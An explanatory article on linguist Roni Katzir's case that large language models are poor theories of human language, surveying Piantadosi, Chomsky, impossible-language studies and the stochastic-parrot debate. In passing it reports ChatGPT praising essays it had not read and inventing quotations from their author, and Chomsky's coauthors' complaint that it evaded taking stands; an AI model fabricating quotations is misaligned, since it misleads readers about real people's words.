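# Roni Katzir's place in the debate over whether large language models understand language

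## What Katzir argued, and the claim he was answering

Roni Katzir is a linguist at Tel Aviv University who argues that large language models, however useful, are poor theories of human language. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece. Katzir joined the public dispute over these systems in March 2023, when he answered Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. Piantadosi had claimed that LLMs are genuine theories of language and that their success refutes the approach of Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative linguistics. Katzir has a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in linguistics from MIT, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Roni Katzir*. He has long studied the role of simplicity in language learning, and this interest shapes much of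 his case against LLMs.

### Language models and generative linguistics

During training, a network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In *What can language models tell us about language?*, the linguist Richard Futrell (2026) uses the example "Colorless green thoughts", after which a model might give "sleep" a probability of 0.3 and "are" 0.2. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that follows, then adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, so that the right word becomes slightly more probable next time. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the network. A typical model trains on hundreds of billions of word pieces this way, and companies usually train it further to answer requests.

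Generative linguists describe a speaker's knowledge of a language as a largely unconscious system of rules, and hold that part of this knowledge is innate. They also want to explain how a child learns those rules from the speech around it. Any finite set of sentences fits many rule systems, so every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children reach generalizations that their input does not justify, so some of that bias must be inborn. Futrell, who thinks linguists have much to learn from LLMs, accepts that both people and networks need a bias, but disagrees with generative linguists about what kind it has to be.

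### Piantadosi's claim

Piantadosi posted his manuscript in March 2023 on LingBuzz, an online archive of linguistics papers. He wrote in the abstract that LLMs undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" that generative linguists had proposed. The published version, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024), makes the same argument in slightly milder wording.

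He supports the idea that a trained network is a theory with an analogy from physics. Imagine a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* as 1/*r* or as 1/*r*². She can write one equation that contains both candidates:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

She then looks for the value of α that makes her measurements most probable. A value near 1 supports 1/*r*, and a value near 0 supports 1/*r*². By fitting a parameter, she has chosen between two theories. Piantadosi holds that training a network does the same on a much larger scale. The possible parameter settings represent a huge space of theories, and training searches that space for one that predicts the text well.

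The obvious worry is that nobody can read the resulting theory. Piantadosi replies by rewriting the gravity equation:

F(r, α) = (α · (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

This is the same function, since the denominator is a roundabout way of writing *r*². A reader would need some work to see which value of α goes with which law, and far more work with a network of billions of weights, but in his view both contain the theory.

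Piantadosi's case against Chomsky rests on language models having learned to produce grammatical text without the innate principles that generative linguists had proposed. Engineers did not build in island constraints, which restrict forming questions out of certain phrases, or any of the other principles. They also did not keep syntax separate from meaning or avoid raw statistics. Piantadosi infers that none of this is necessary for learning a grammar. He concedes that the models of the time had learned from at least a few thousand times as much language as a child receives, but predicts that small design changes would let models learn from much less.

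The gravity analogy leaves open whether an LLM is a theory of what speakers have in their heads, and much of the later dispute is about that question. Physicists measure gravity, so the law that best fits their data is a law about gravity. An LLM's data are texts, so parameters that fit them well are in the first place a theory of which words tend to follow which. It takes a further argument to show that they are also a theory of what speakers have in their heads.

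### Katzir's reply

Katzir dated the first version of his reply 17 March 2023, and the journal *Biolinguistics* published a lightly revised text on 15 December. *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023) begins with the point that engineers designed LLMs to be useful. If the models also turned out to explain the human mind, Katzir writes, that would be as startling as a new drone that happened to solve an open problem about bird flight. He made the same point more plainly in an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, *ChatGPT isn't even close to being intelligent*. Building aircraft is a separate project from studying birds, which corresponds to linguistics as he practices it, and nobody supposes that a better plane settles how birds fly.

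The comparison creates little more than a presumption, because engineered systems have sometimes helped to explain natural ones. Futrell points to vision research, in which networks trained only to classify images developed edge detectors in their first layer, similar to those in the visual cortex of macaques. This helped researchers explain why brains detect edges. Katzir calls LLMs unpromising from the outset as models of cognition, but he sets that point aside and rests his case on five objections that he regards as standard empirical tests.

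Katzir's first objection is about learning. A model of human learners should draw the distinctions that people draw after a similar amount of language, and Katzir reports that LLMs miss some that every English-speaking child has mastered, even when the models have had far more text. He adds that a larger model with more data could not support Piantadosi's claim, because the test is what a learner acquires from the amount of language a child gets. He has kept working on this objection. Tel Aviv University's *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026) announced a longer treatment, in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, that he wrote with Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla.

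Katzir also appeals to patterns that languages share. No known language has a word "gleeb" that would make "Gleeb boys smoke" mean that there are more boys than smokers, although the verb "outnumber" can express that relation. Generative linguists trace such gaps to innate biases, and Katzir sees nothing in an LLM that would produce them. Researchers have since studied the question by training models on impossible languages, which are artificial languages with rules that linguists think no human language has, such as rules that count words.

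His objection about generalization also applies outside language. He gave ChatGPT a few strings of letters that followed a simple pattern, and it continued them incorrectly. Katzir blames the training method, since he and his colleagues had obtained perfect solutions to similar patterns from small networks by rewarding short hypotheses as well as accurate ones.

The rest of the argument depends on two distinctions that generative linguists draw and that, according to Katzir, LLMs lack. The first is between competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, which is what the speaker manages to do with limited memory, time and attention. Most readers get lost in the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died," yet it follows the ordinary rules of English: the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. People can often work this out on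 a second look, so their mistake came from limited memory rather than a gap in their knowledge. When an LLM misreads such a sentence, Katzir argues, the fault is in its knowledge, and asking GPT-3.5 to think longer about a similar example did not help. Later models that write out their reasoning before answering do benefit from extra time. This weakens the claim that time can never help an LLM, but it does not show that LLMs' limits resemble those of human memory.

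Grammaticality is whether a sentence is correct in a language, and likelihood is how probable it is that someone produces it. English speakers quite often produce "the key to the cabinets are" because a plural noun comes right before the verb, and they often correct it on rereading. The phrase is therefore fairly likely but ungrammatical. A grammatical sentence can also be less likely than an ungrammatical one. Futrell reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the grammatical sentence about 64 times less probable.

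Katzir argues that a system that can judge sentences only by their probability lacks a distinction that all people have, between how probable a sentence is and whether it is grammatical. Futrell agrees that the two differ but treats probability as evidence of grammaticality when the comparison is fair. He uses minimal pairs, nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, so that rare words affect both alike. GPT-2 assigns "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of the same sentence with "key". This result does not answer Katzir's objection, because recovering grammaticality from well-chosen comparisons does not show that the model itself distinguishes it from probability.

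Katzir also concedes that LLMs are successful engineering tools. He does not fault the people who made them, and he sees no reason to doubt that someone could build more human-like AI. His view of what is innate is not fixed. He and Viola Schmitt are leading *Reintegrating Linguistics*, a NOMIS Foundation project running from 2026 to 2029, on the possibility that much of the structure of language comes from constraints on meaning rather than from a richly structured innate syntax.

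### Four questions inside "understanding"

The usual question in this dispute, whether LLMs understand language, combines four questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a model performs well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. The evidence that LLMs perform well is strong. Futrell cites work by Gašper Beguš and colleagues in which the most advanced models drew accurate syntactic trees for some challenging sentences, a task linguistics students practice.

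Whether a model grasps meaning is harder to settle. A system might handle words fluently while its symbols connect only to other symbols, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The comparison comes from Stevan Harnad, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it in describing a field that "remains deeply divided" on the question. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) proposes that even the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of meaning, and that deeper understanding draws on knowledge and mechanisms outside that system. If so, the question may not have a yes-or-no answer.

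A model could do well on both counts without learning as people do, since two learners can reach the same ability from very different data. Even a model that learned exactly as people do might not explain anything about them. Katzir jokes in a footnote that if there are around a hundred billion parameters to interpret, one might simply use a living child as the model. A child speaks well, knows what words mean and learns as humans learn, but having one in the laboratory does not explain how children do these things.

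Katzir's thesis is about learning and explanation. He treats poor performance as a sign that LLMs learn or represent language differently from people, so he can allow that later models will do better on his examples. He also told Calcalist that current models "do not understand", and he closes his article by endorsing the label "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues had introduced in 2021. But none of his five objections has a premise about meaning, so a reader could accept all five and reject both remarks.

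### The 2026 lecture

Katzir restated his position on 23 January 2026 in an online session he shared with Futrell, hosted by GLOW, an association of generative linguists. His lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (2026), replaces the drone in his earlier analogy with a biplane. He compares a "biplane theory" of bird flight with what he and the linguist Danny Fox call the LLM Theory, the claim that current LLMs are themselves good theories of human language. He separately addresses the Proxy View, the weaker claim that LLMs are not such theories but that their success supports some other theory with few built-in linguistic biases.

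What is new is the emphasis on inference to the best explanation, the principle that scientists should accept whichever hypothesis best explains their data. Katzir expresses it as a formula. Among the available hypotheses, choose the H that minimizes

|H| + |D : H|

Here |H| is the length of the hypothesis, and |D : H| is the length of the data D when encoded using that hypothesis. Learning theorists call this criterion minimum description length (MDL). A hypothesis that lists every observed sentence makes |D : H| tiny but |H| enormous. One that permits any string of words is very short but does nothing to shorten the encoding of the data, so |D : H| is large. A good grammar keeps the sum low because it is compact but still rules out many strings.

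Katzir argues that training an LLM reduces |D : H|, the length of the data's description given a hypothesis, but neglects |H|, the length of the hypothesis itself. Piantadosi had already noted that making a text as probable as possible is the same as giving it the shortest description, and had counted this in the models' favor. Katzir replies that this covers only the first of the two terms to be minimized. Futrell told the same audience that large networks have an implicit bias toward simple solutions, even though their architecture does not impose one. If Futrell is right, training does take something like |H| into account, and the question becomes whether it favors the hypotheses a child would.

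In the lecture, Katzir returns to all of his 2023 objections. He now treats the missing distinctions as flaws in the architecture and poor generalization as a flaw in the training objective. He argues from evidence about learning and cross-linguistic patterns that an LLM's "programming language", the format in which it represents what it learns, is unlike the human one. In 2023 he had shown GPT-3.5 failing on nested clauses, but he now argues that the better models still do not match people, because people plainly find such sentences difficult and there is no evidence that LLMs do. He concludes that the LLM Theory fails as an explanation, and that the Proxy View is potentially interesting but has so far produced no challenge to linguistic theory.

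## How Katzir's view compares with Chomsky's and with the "stochastic parrots" critique

On 8 March 2023, nine days before the date on Katzir's reply to Piantadosi, the New York Times published "The False Promise of ChatGPT", an essay by Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. Katzir thanks Chomsky in his acknowledgments but does not cite the essay. Katzir and Chomsky both reject LLMs as models of the human mind, but Chomsky and his coauthors make broader claims, and researchers have since tested one of them.

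### The New York Times essay

The essay's central complaint is that chatbots predict but do not explain. Bove (2023), in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*, quoted its main passages the same day. Chomsky and his coauthors write that an intelligent being can say what is and will be the case, and also "what could and could not be the case". A tide table compiled from old records, for example, may predict high water accurately without explaining why there are tides or how they would change if the Moon were farther away.

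The essay then applies this idea to language, arguing that people have an innate universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn, whereas ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell (2025), *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). If that is right, an LLM cannot explain why human languages are the way they are, because it would have learned the alternatives just as well. The essay supports the claim with a link to one study, published by Mitchell and Bowers in 2020. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than ChatGPT's, on text with partly reversed sentences or randomized vocabularies, and the networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

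Chomsky and his coauthors' remaining objection to ChatGPT is moral. They complain that it summarizes the standard arguments, refuses to take a stand and shifts responsibility to its creators. They liken this to the "banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for wrongdoing by people who do not think about what they are doing. In their view, the programmers could not give ChatGPT moral principles to reason from, so they kept it from saying anything new on controversial subjects. This criticism does not follow from any claim about grammar. It applies to the product as it was in early 2023, and a company could train the same network to take sides.

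Katzir makes no moral charge in his 2023 article. He comes closest to one in his 2026 lecture, where he observes that people distinguish what is correct from what is probable in art, moral judgment and science as well as in language. Since LLMs output only probabilities, he worries about what this implies for their role in society.

### Where Katzir and Chomsky's allies part

Katzir shares the essay's premises about innateness and the poverty of the stimulus, and he also asks for explanation. He disagrees with Chomsky's closest allies about whether probability and neural networks have any place in the study of language.

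Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, are stricter, calling LLMs "useless for linguistics". They argue that an LLM calculates probabilities over strings of words, much as Andrei Markov did in 1913 with the vowels and consonants of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The human mind, they say, builds hierarchical structures, which determine what a sentence means. They add that children can build some of these structures without relevant input, and that at certain stages they use structures that the adults around them do not. They conclude that an LLM in its current probabilistic form can never be a model of language.

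Futrell and the linguist Kyle Mahowald think the argument from probability fails. Children also learn from a stream of sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sound. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) also point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar builds phrases inside phrases and assigns a probability to each rule.

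On this narrow point Katzir is closer to Futrell than to Bolhuis. He sees no problem with a child using probabilities to choose among grammars, though he keeps probabilities out of the grammars themselves. If grammars could refer to probabilities, he reasons, linguists should occasionally find a rule of syntax that is sensitive to them, and so far they have not. The MDL criterion can be read as choosing among grammars by probability. A description of *n* bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so if shorter grammars start out as more probable, the grammar with the smallest total |H| + |D : H| is also the most probable one given the data.

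Katzir has also trained neural networks on this criterion, which suggests that he considers them relevant to linguistics. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026), he and his coauthors accept that an LLM's success could in principle weaken the case for an innate bias, though they argue that no LLM has yet done so. Bolhuis and colleagues rule out in advance that an LLM's success could count as such evidence.

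Katzir's argument also doesn't depend on the essay's claim that such programs are "unlimited" in what they can learn. He claims that LLMs and people find different things easy to learn, which is compatible with LLMs having limits of their own, such as their trouble with letter patterns.

### Testing LLMs on impossible languages

In *Mission* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, carried out the first extensive test of the essay's claim on the kind of network that LLMs use. They made twelve artificial languages, each by applying a rule to every sentence in a body of English text. They then trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language and on unaltered or nearly unaltered English, repeating every training run five times from different random starting points.

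Their main measure was perplexity. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, the surprisal of that word is −log₂ *p*, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. A language counts as easier to learn if perplexity falls faster and further during training.

GPT-2 did better on English than on any altered version. It did worst when the words of each sentence were in random order, and next worst when the order was scrambled by a fixed rule for each sentence length. It came much closer to its English performance on reversed sentences and on sentences shuffled only within groups of three word pieces.

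The rules that count words are the most interesting to linguists, because they resemble the rules that linguists have called impossible. In the control language, a marker right after the verb showed whether the verb was singular or plural. The marker came four words later in one of the other versions and four word pieces later in the other. Overall perplexity hardly differed between the three. When Kallini and colleagues measured only the marker's surprisal, they found that GPT-2 predicted the marker best in its natural place, although the model also learned the counting rules to some extent.

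"Mission: Impossible Language Models" suggests that GPT-2 shares human language's preference for information locality, meaning that words which help to predict each other tend to be close together. Nobody programmed this preference into the network as a rule of grammar. The results refute the claim that GPT-2 learns all languages with equal ease. They are weaker evidence that it has a human-like bias against counting, since the differences were smallest for the languages with counting rules.

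Bowers and Mitchell press this last point, arguing that randomly ordered words have no word order to learn and that a language with a different arbitrary order for each sentence length would be hard for any learner. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics, which imply that a learner that does well on one type of data must do badly on another. They conclude that an LLM's success on some impossible languages refutes it as a model of human learning, and that we can learn nothing from its failure on others. But the theorems also pose a problem for the essay that Bowers and Mitchell are defending, because no learner can be literally unlimited if the theorems apply.

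### Conflicting results in other languages

A later study, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* by Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), had a different result. They trained GPT-2 on about 90 million word tokens from Wikipedia in each of nine languages, including Finnish, Greek, Hebrew and Russian. All three have worked with Katzir, and Bolhuis and colleagues list him as a fourth author when they cite an early version, but the title page does not. Ziv, Lan and Chemla altered each language in six ways and compared the perplexity of the natural and altered versions throughout training.

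The natural version was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is close to an even split (p = 0.892), but the results varied with the type of alteration. When the alteration swapped neighboring words, the natural version was easier in eight of the nine languages. It was easier in only two languages each when the alteration reversed whole sentences and when it exchanged the first and third words, turning "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" into "Ideas green colorless sleep furiously". GPT-2 therefore seems to have biases, but they do not reliably favor human languages.

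Some of these cases are weaker evidence than others. Full reversal mirrors the word order but keeps every phrase together, so a learner biased toward hierarchical structure might not reject it. Ziv and colleagues count it as impossible because it disrupts other principles, such as those linking pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Swapping the first and third words is a better test because that rule ignores phrases.

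The paper also reports that each language grouped with its own altered versions, so that altered English, for example, was still easier than natural Russian. This finding is weaker evidence because Russian word endings carry some information that English expresses with separate words, and that difference alone can change perplexity per word.

Ziv and colleagues, including Katzir, used a smaller network and four languages. English, Italian and Russian were easier to learn than versions with the last part of each sentence reversed, but all four natural languages were harder than versions with the first and third words swapped. Bowers and Mitchell cite partial reversal as something the models learned without trouble, although it is the only alteration that Ziv and colleagues count as possible support for the other side. Ziv and colleagues call inferences from such experiments "particularly weak",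 partly because history and the needs of communication also shape languages.

It is unclear why the studies disagree. The nine-language study used a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into units) and different training settings. The researchers admit that these choices could have affected the result, but argue that a sound measure of learnability should not be so sensitive to them. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which GPT-2 small ended with a prediction error of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. This gap is much clearer than the one in the nine-language study, but it comes from only one training run per language. All these experiments used small networks, so none directly tests the models behind current chatbots.

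### What would count as a human-like result

More data will not settle the dispute unless the two sides agree on what a human-like learner should do. Futrell and Mahowald deny that such a learner must fail to learn impossible languages. They point to a 2003 experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real Italian rules and invented, impossible ones based on word position. The participants learned both with about the same speed and accuracy. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its brain scans, in which a network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules.

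If the brain response is the relevant evidence, perplexity is the wrong metric, because it measures how well a model learned rather than how it learned. Kallini and colleagues did look inside GPT-2, by swapping activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to find where the network tracked number. It used the same mechanism for the natural rule and both counting rules, though it learned the natural rule sooner. This fits Bolhuis's position better than Futrell's, although GPT-2 activations and brain scans are only loosely comparable.

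Kallini and Potts, who both co-wrote the 2024 study, now want to use LLMs to investigate the boundary between possible and impossible languages. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), they accept that the results from Ziv and colleagues are mixed, and regard mismatches between LLMs and people as informative too. They propose changing the networks until they separate the two kinds of language better, for example by limiting their memory for earlier words. Researchers would then need to state how each change relates to human cognition.

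Katzir had anticipated something like this in a 2023 footnote. He wrote that one could build representations and biases from linguistics into an LLM, but that linguistic theory would then be guiding the design of LLMs, the reverse of what Piantadosi proposed. That objection applies only partly to the program, because limiting a network's memory is not a principle of grammar. If limiting memory were enough to produce human-like preferences, that would count against the need for a specifically linguistic bias.

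### What "stochastic parrot" means

The label that Katzir endorsed, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the computational linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Bender and her colleagues argue that a language model strings words together according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Much of the paper is about harm, including environmental damage, financial costs, hidden biases and the potential for deception.

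The argument about meaning comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A model trained only to predict text receives only form. They conclude that the model cannot learn meaning from form, because form does not contain that relation.

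They illustrate this with two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

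A current chatbot would give a sensible answer about the bear, so the thought experiment is a poor guide to how well models perform. This does not refute the principle behind it, because the chatbot may have read a lot of similar advice. Whether the principle holds depends on whether patterns in text can carry enough information about the world to replace direct contact with it. The principle applies less directly to models trained on images as well as text.

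### Katzir's evidence and the claim about meaning

In a footnote to the label "stochastic parrots", Katzir notes that real parrots, unlike LLMs, are intelligent. His evidence does not show that the label fits, because a system can misjudge sentences and continue patterns wrongly while still grasping meaning. For example, an adult learning English may misjudge a complicated sentence but still know what a dog is.

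Katzir's objections also don't depend on the claim about meaning. His letter strings, for example, have no meaning, so a model that fails to continue them isn't failing to understand what they mean. The small MDL networks that succeeded on similar patterns also had access only to form. By Bender and Koller's standard they are as much parrots as ChatGPT, yet Katzir presents them as an improvement. Bender and Koller's octopus is also brilliant at finding patterns in form, whereas Katzir says LLMs are not.

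Those who say that current models understand language usually point to what the models can do. Futrell and Mahowald write that people can now have long, coherent conversations with the best models, and that it is hard to maintain that these models "do not understand language at all", even if their understanding differs from ours. They also cite experiments that found abstract grammatical structure inside LLMs. These findings are a good reply to anyone who thinks the models merely repeat word sequences, but they do not answer Bender and Koller, who would want to know what connects that structure to the world.

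Another reply separates what a sentence means from whether its producer understands it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They base this on the social conventions of English and do not assume that the chatbot has a mind or intentions. In one of their examples, ChatGPT praised essays by the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had not retrieved, and attributed to her lines she had never written. Calling those quotations false presupposes that ChatGPT's sentences mean something. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the parrot critique is wrong that chatbots' text lacks meaning, but it could still be right that chatbots don't understand the text.

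Bender has held to her position. In a debate described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she discussed whether chatbots really understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an LLM. In 2026 she was still presenting the octopus argument and objecting to comparisons between LLMs and children, who learn language in rich social situations. Katzir's case depends on that comparison. He grants that children have information that text lacks, which could give them an unfair advantage on tasks involving knowledge of the world. But he knows of no reason to think it would help them learn the grammatical constraints he tests LLMs on.

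## Can a language model be a theory of language? The defenders' answers

Piantadosi answered his critics in a postscript he added to his manuscript in the summer of 2023. Katzir responded in a long footnote to his own article, which appeared that December. They disagreed most directly about universals, the patterns across languages that Katzir attributes to innate biases.

### Universals

The missing word "gleeb" is one case of a general pattern. Words like "every", "some" and "most" are quantifiers, which relate two groups, such as boys and smokers. A quantifier is conservative if only members of the first group matter to its truth. In symbols, Q is conservative when

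Q(A, B) is true exactly when Q(A, A ∩ B) is true

where A ∩ B contains whatever belongs to both groups. "Every boy smokes" passes this test, because it is equivalent to "Every boy is a boy who smokes". "Gleeb" fails it. Suppose a town has ten boys, four of whom smoke, and twenty adult smokers. "Gleeb boys smoke" is false, because there are 24 smokers and only ten boys. "Gleeb boys are boys who smoke" is true, because only four people are boys who smoke.

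Few logically possible quantifiers are conservative. In a world with two individuals, each can belong to A only, B only, both or neither, which makes 16 situations. A quantifier is either true or false in each situation, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible quantifiers. The truth value of a conservative quantifier doesn't depend on whether an individual belongs to B only or to neither. That leaves nine distinguishable situations and 2⁹, or 512, conservative quantifiers.

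Piantadosi doubts that an innate bias explains the pattern. He says that studies of how children learn quantifiers have had mixed results, and cites papers that he says derive conservativity from more general principles. Katzir replies that these papers study ease of learning, simplicity and efficient communication, and that none of them derives conservativity. If Katzir is right about the papers, Piantadosi has no alternative explanation yet, but this doesn't show that conservativity is innate.

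They had a similar exchange about sound patterns. No known language has a sound rule that works like a palindrome, whereas sentence structure is full of nesting. Piantadosi suggests that limits on memory or sequence processing could explain the missing palindromes. He adds that monkeys can learn mirror patterns, though with difficulty, and that even crows show hierarchical behavior, so hierarchy probably isn't part of an innate syntax. Katzir answers that his point was the contrast between sounds and sentences within human language. Katzir's argument is stronger here, because a general limit on memory should affect sentences too.

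The exchange about question words is less conclusive. "With a hammer" cannot answer "How did you know the man who broke the window?", because "how" cannot refer to an event inside the relative clause. Piantadosi cites work that attributes such restrictions to frequency, memory, discourse or pragmatics, and Katzir cites work that rejects these explanations.

Piantadosi also argues that researchers may do better to leave innate constraints out at first, even if people have them. He compares this to learning to juggle with balls before trying knives. A linguist who assumes that a pattern is innate may never discover that communication or social life produced it. This is reasonable advice about research strategy, but it gives no reason to think that an unconstrained network is already the right theory.

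### Must people be able to understand a theory?

Other critics had complained that LLMs explain nothing, because nobody knows how they produce grammatical sentences. Piantadosi concedes that nobody knows, but denies that a scientific theory must be simple enough for people to grasp. He writes that there is probably no simple theory of why IBM's shares have a particular price or why an oxygen molecule hits a particular place on his eyeball, and that language might be similar. He adds that generative explanations are also incomplete, since nobody has shown how brains or genes encode the principles they rely on.

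The oxygen example can also support the other side. Physicists cannot follow every molecule in a room, but they can explain air pressure with short laws about large numbers of molecules. In his 2026 lecture, Katzir describes laws as "isolatable parts of best explanations" and notes that a law can hold even when other factors obscure it. Conservativity looks like a simple regularity of this kind, and the full theory of language should account for it even if that theory is too complex to grasp.

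### Predicting judgments about verbs

Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, apply Piantadosi's idea to one topic, the sentence patterns in which a verb can appear. English speakers can say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". They can also say "The man laughed", but they have to say "Someone made the man laugh" rather than "Someone laughed the man".

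These judgments come in degrees, which most linguistic theories do not predict in detail. The theory of statistical preemption comes closer, holding that the more often people hear "made the man laugh" where "laughed the man" would have fitted, the worse "laughed the man" sounds. But to get numerical predictions from this theory, a researcher must decide what to count, and it is unclear, for example, whether "She laughed him out of town" is an instance of the same pattern as "laughed the man".

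Ambridge and Blything asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to rate such sentences on a five-point scale. In one prompt, they presented "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark" as descriptions of the same event and asked how acceptable one of them was. They compared the model's ratings with those from an earlier study of 48 University of Liverpool students. For each verb, they calculated how strongly the model and the students preferred one pattern to the other. These preferences correlated at r = 0.92, so the model's preferences account for about 85 percent of the variation in the students'. The raw ratings correlated at 0.84 for sentences with "made" and 0.90 for those without.

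Ambridge and Blything tell readers who wonder where the theory is that "the model is the theory". A reviewer had objected that English speakers also give reliable judgments and nobody calls them theories. Ambridge and Blything reply that engineers built the LLM, and that the hundreds of design choices in its code are a theory of how people acquire language. The correlation shows that the model predicts ratings well, but not that a fully worked-out rival would do worse, since Ambridge and Blything's main complaint about rival theories is that they provide no comparable numbers.

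### Fox and Katzir's reply, and Müller's criticism of both sides

Fox and Katzir replied in the same issue of *Theoretical Linguistics*. Ginsburg (2025) quotes their argument that a sonnet from an LLM, or a match between the LLM's activity and brain scans, matters only if it helps researchers choose between theories. In a conclusion quoted by Müller (2025) in *Large Language Models*, they write that the best theories of human language distinguish competence from performance and correctness from likelihood, and also include constituency, entailment and modularity. They say the LLM Theory is not a scientific theory at all because it cannot derive these properties.

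Katzir's lecture slides give examples of constituency, entailment and modularity. Constituency means that words group into phrases. English speakers can move the phrase "talk to Kim" to the front, as in "Talk to Kim, John will", but they cannot say "Talk to, John will Kim".

Entailment affects where the word "ever" can appear. "Kim spoke to every student who ever smoked" is fine, but the same sentence with "some" is not. If Kim spoke to every student who smoked, she must also have spoken to every student who smoked cigars. That inference fails with "some", and linguists have proposed that "ever" can appear only where this kind of inference is valid.

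The example of modularity is the sentence "Kim only has more than THREE children". Speakers reject it, although it could sensibly mean that she has exactly four. Fox and the linguist Martin Hackl proposed in 2006 that grammar treats every amount as endlessly divisible, like a length. If so, whatever amount above three Kim has, she also has more than some smaller amount above three, so "only" rules out every possibility. On this account, the grammar is a separate module with no access to the fact that children come in whole numbers. An LLM might give the sentence a low rating, but the rating would not explain why people reject it.

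Stefan Müller, a linguist at Humboldt University in Berlin, disagrees with both sides. He thinks Chomsky's claims about innateness had failed long before LLMs existed, so he isn't trying to protect them. But he also thinks a theory consists of statements about some part of the world, including laws, and that a trained network contains no such statements. He argues that a perfect artificial copy of someone's brain would judge sentences just as the Liverpool students did, but would be a feat of engineering and not a theory of language. He adds that engineers understand the code that trains an LLM but not the resulting network, and that Ambridge and Blything confuse the two.

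Müller also thinks Fox and Katzir draw the wrong conclusion. Many usage-based linguists, who hold that grammar emerges from experience with language, reject the distinction between competence and performance. This may make their theories wrong, but they are still theories.

Müller's criticisms suggest a better way to state what the defenders of LLMs have in mind, as a claim that could turn out to be false: "People learn language as this network does, by getting better at predicting words." Researchers can then use the network to work out what the claim predicts. Ambridge and Blything come close to this when they point to the engineers' design choices. Katzir's objections about likelihood and competence can also be read as tests of this claim.

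### Can LLMs tell unlikely from incorrect?

In April 2023, Katzir gave GPT-4 the beginning of a sentence, "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", although the subject, "duck", is singular. Katzir took this to illustrate that LLMs rate sentences only by their likelihood.

The two verbs differ in much more than number, however. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, point out that word frequency, sentence length, memory limits and plausibility all affect probability. This is why GPT-2 finds "Snails died the old" more probable than "The ancient crustaceans expired", which has rarer words. A controlled experiment removes the effect of frequency by combining both subjects with both verbs:

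[log P(are | keys) − log P(is | keys)] − [log P(are | key) − log P(is | key)]

Here P(are | keys) is the probability of "are" after a beginning such as "The keys to the cabinet". If "are" is simply more common than "is", this raises both brackets equally and cancels out. The remainder shows whether the model adjusts the verb to the subject. Katzir's own 2026 slides use the fairer choice between "are" and "is" in a similar sentence about a duck.

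Futrell and Mahowald add that the same factors affect human judgments, yet linguists still infer an underlying grammar from those judgments. An LLM could therefore have grammatical knowledge even though it outputs probabilities. As with simple minimal pairs, though, the researcher, rather than the model, does the subtraction that separates grammar from probability.

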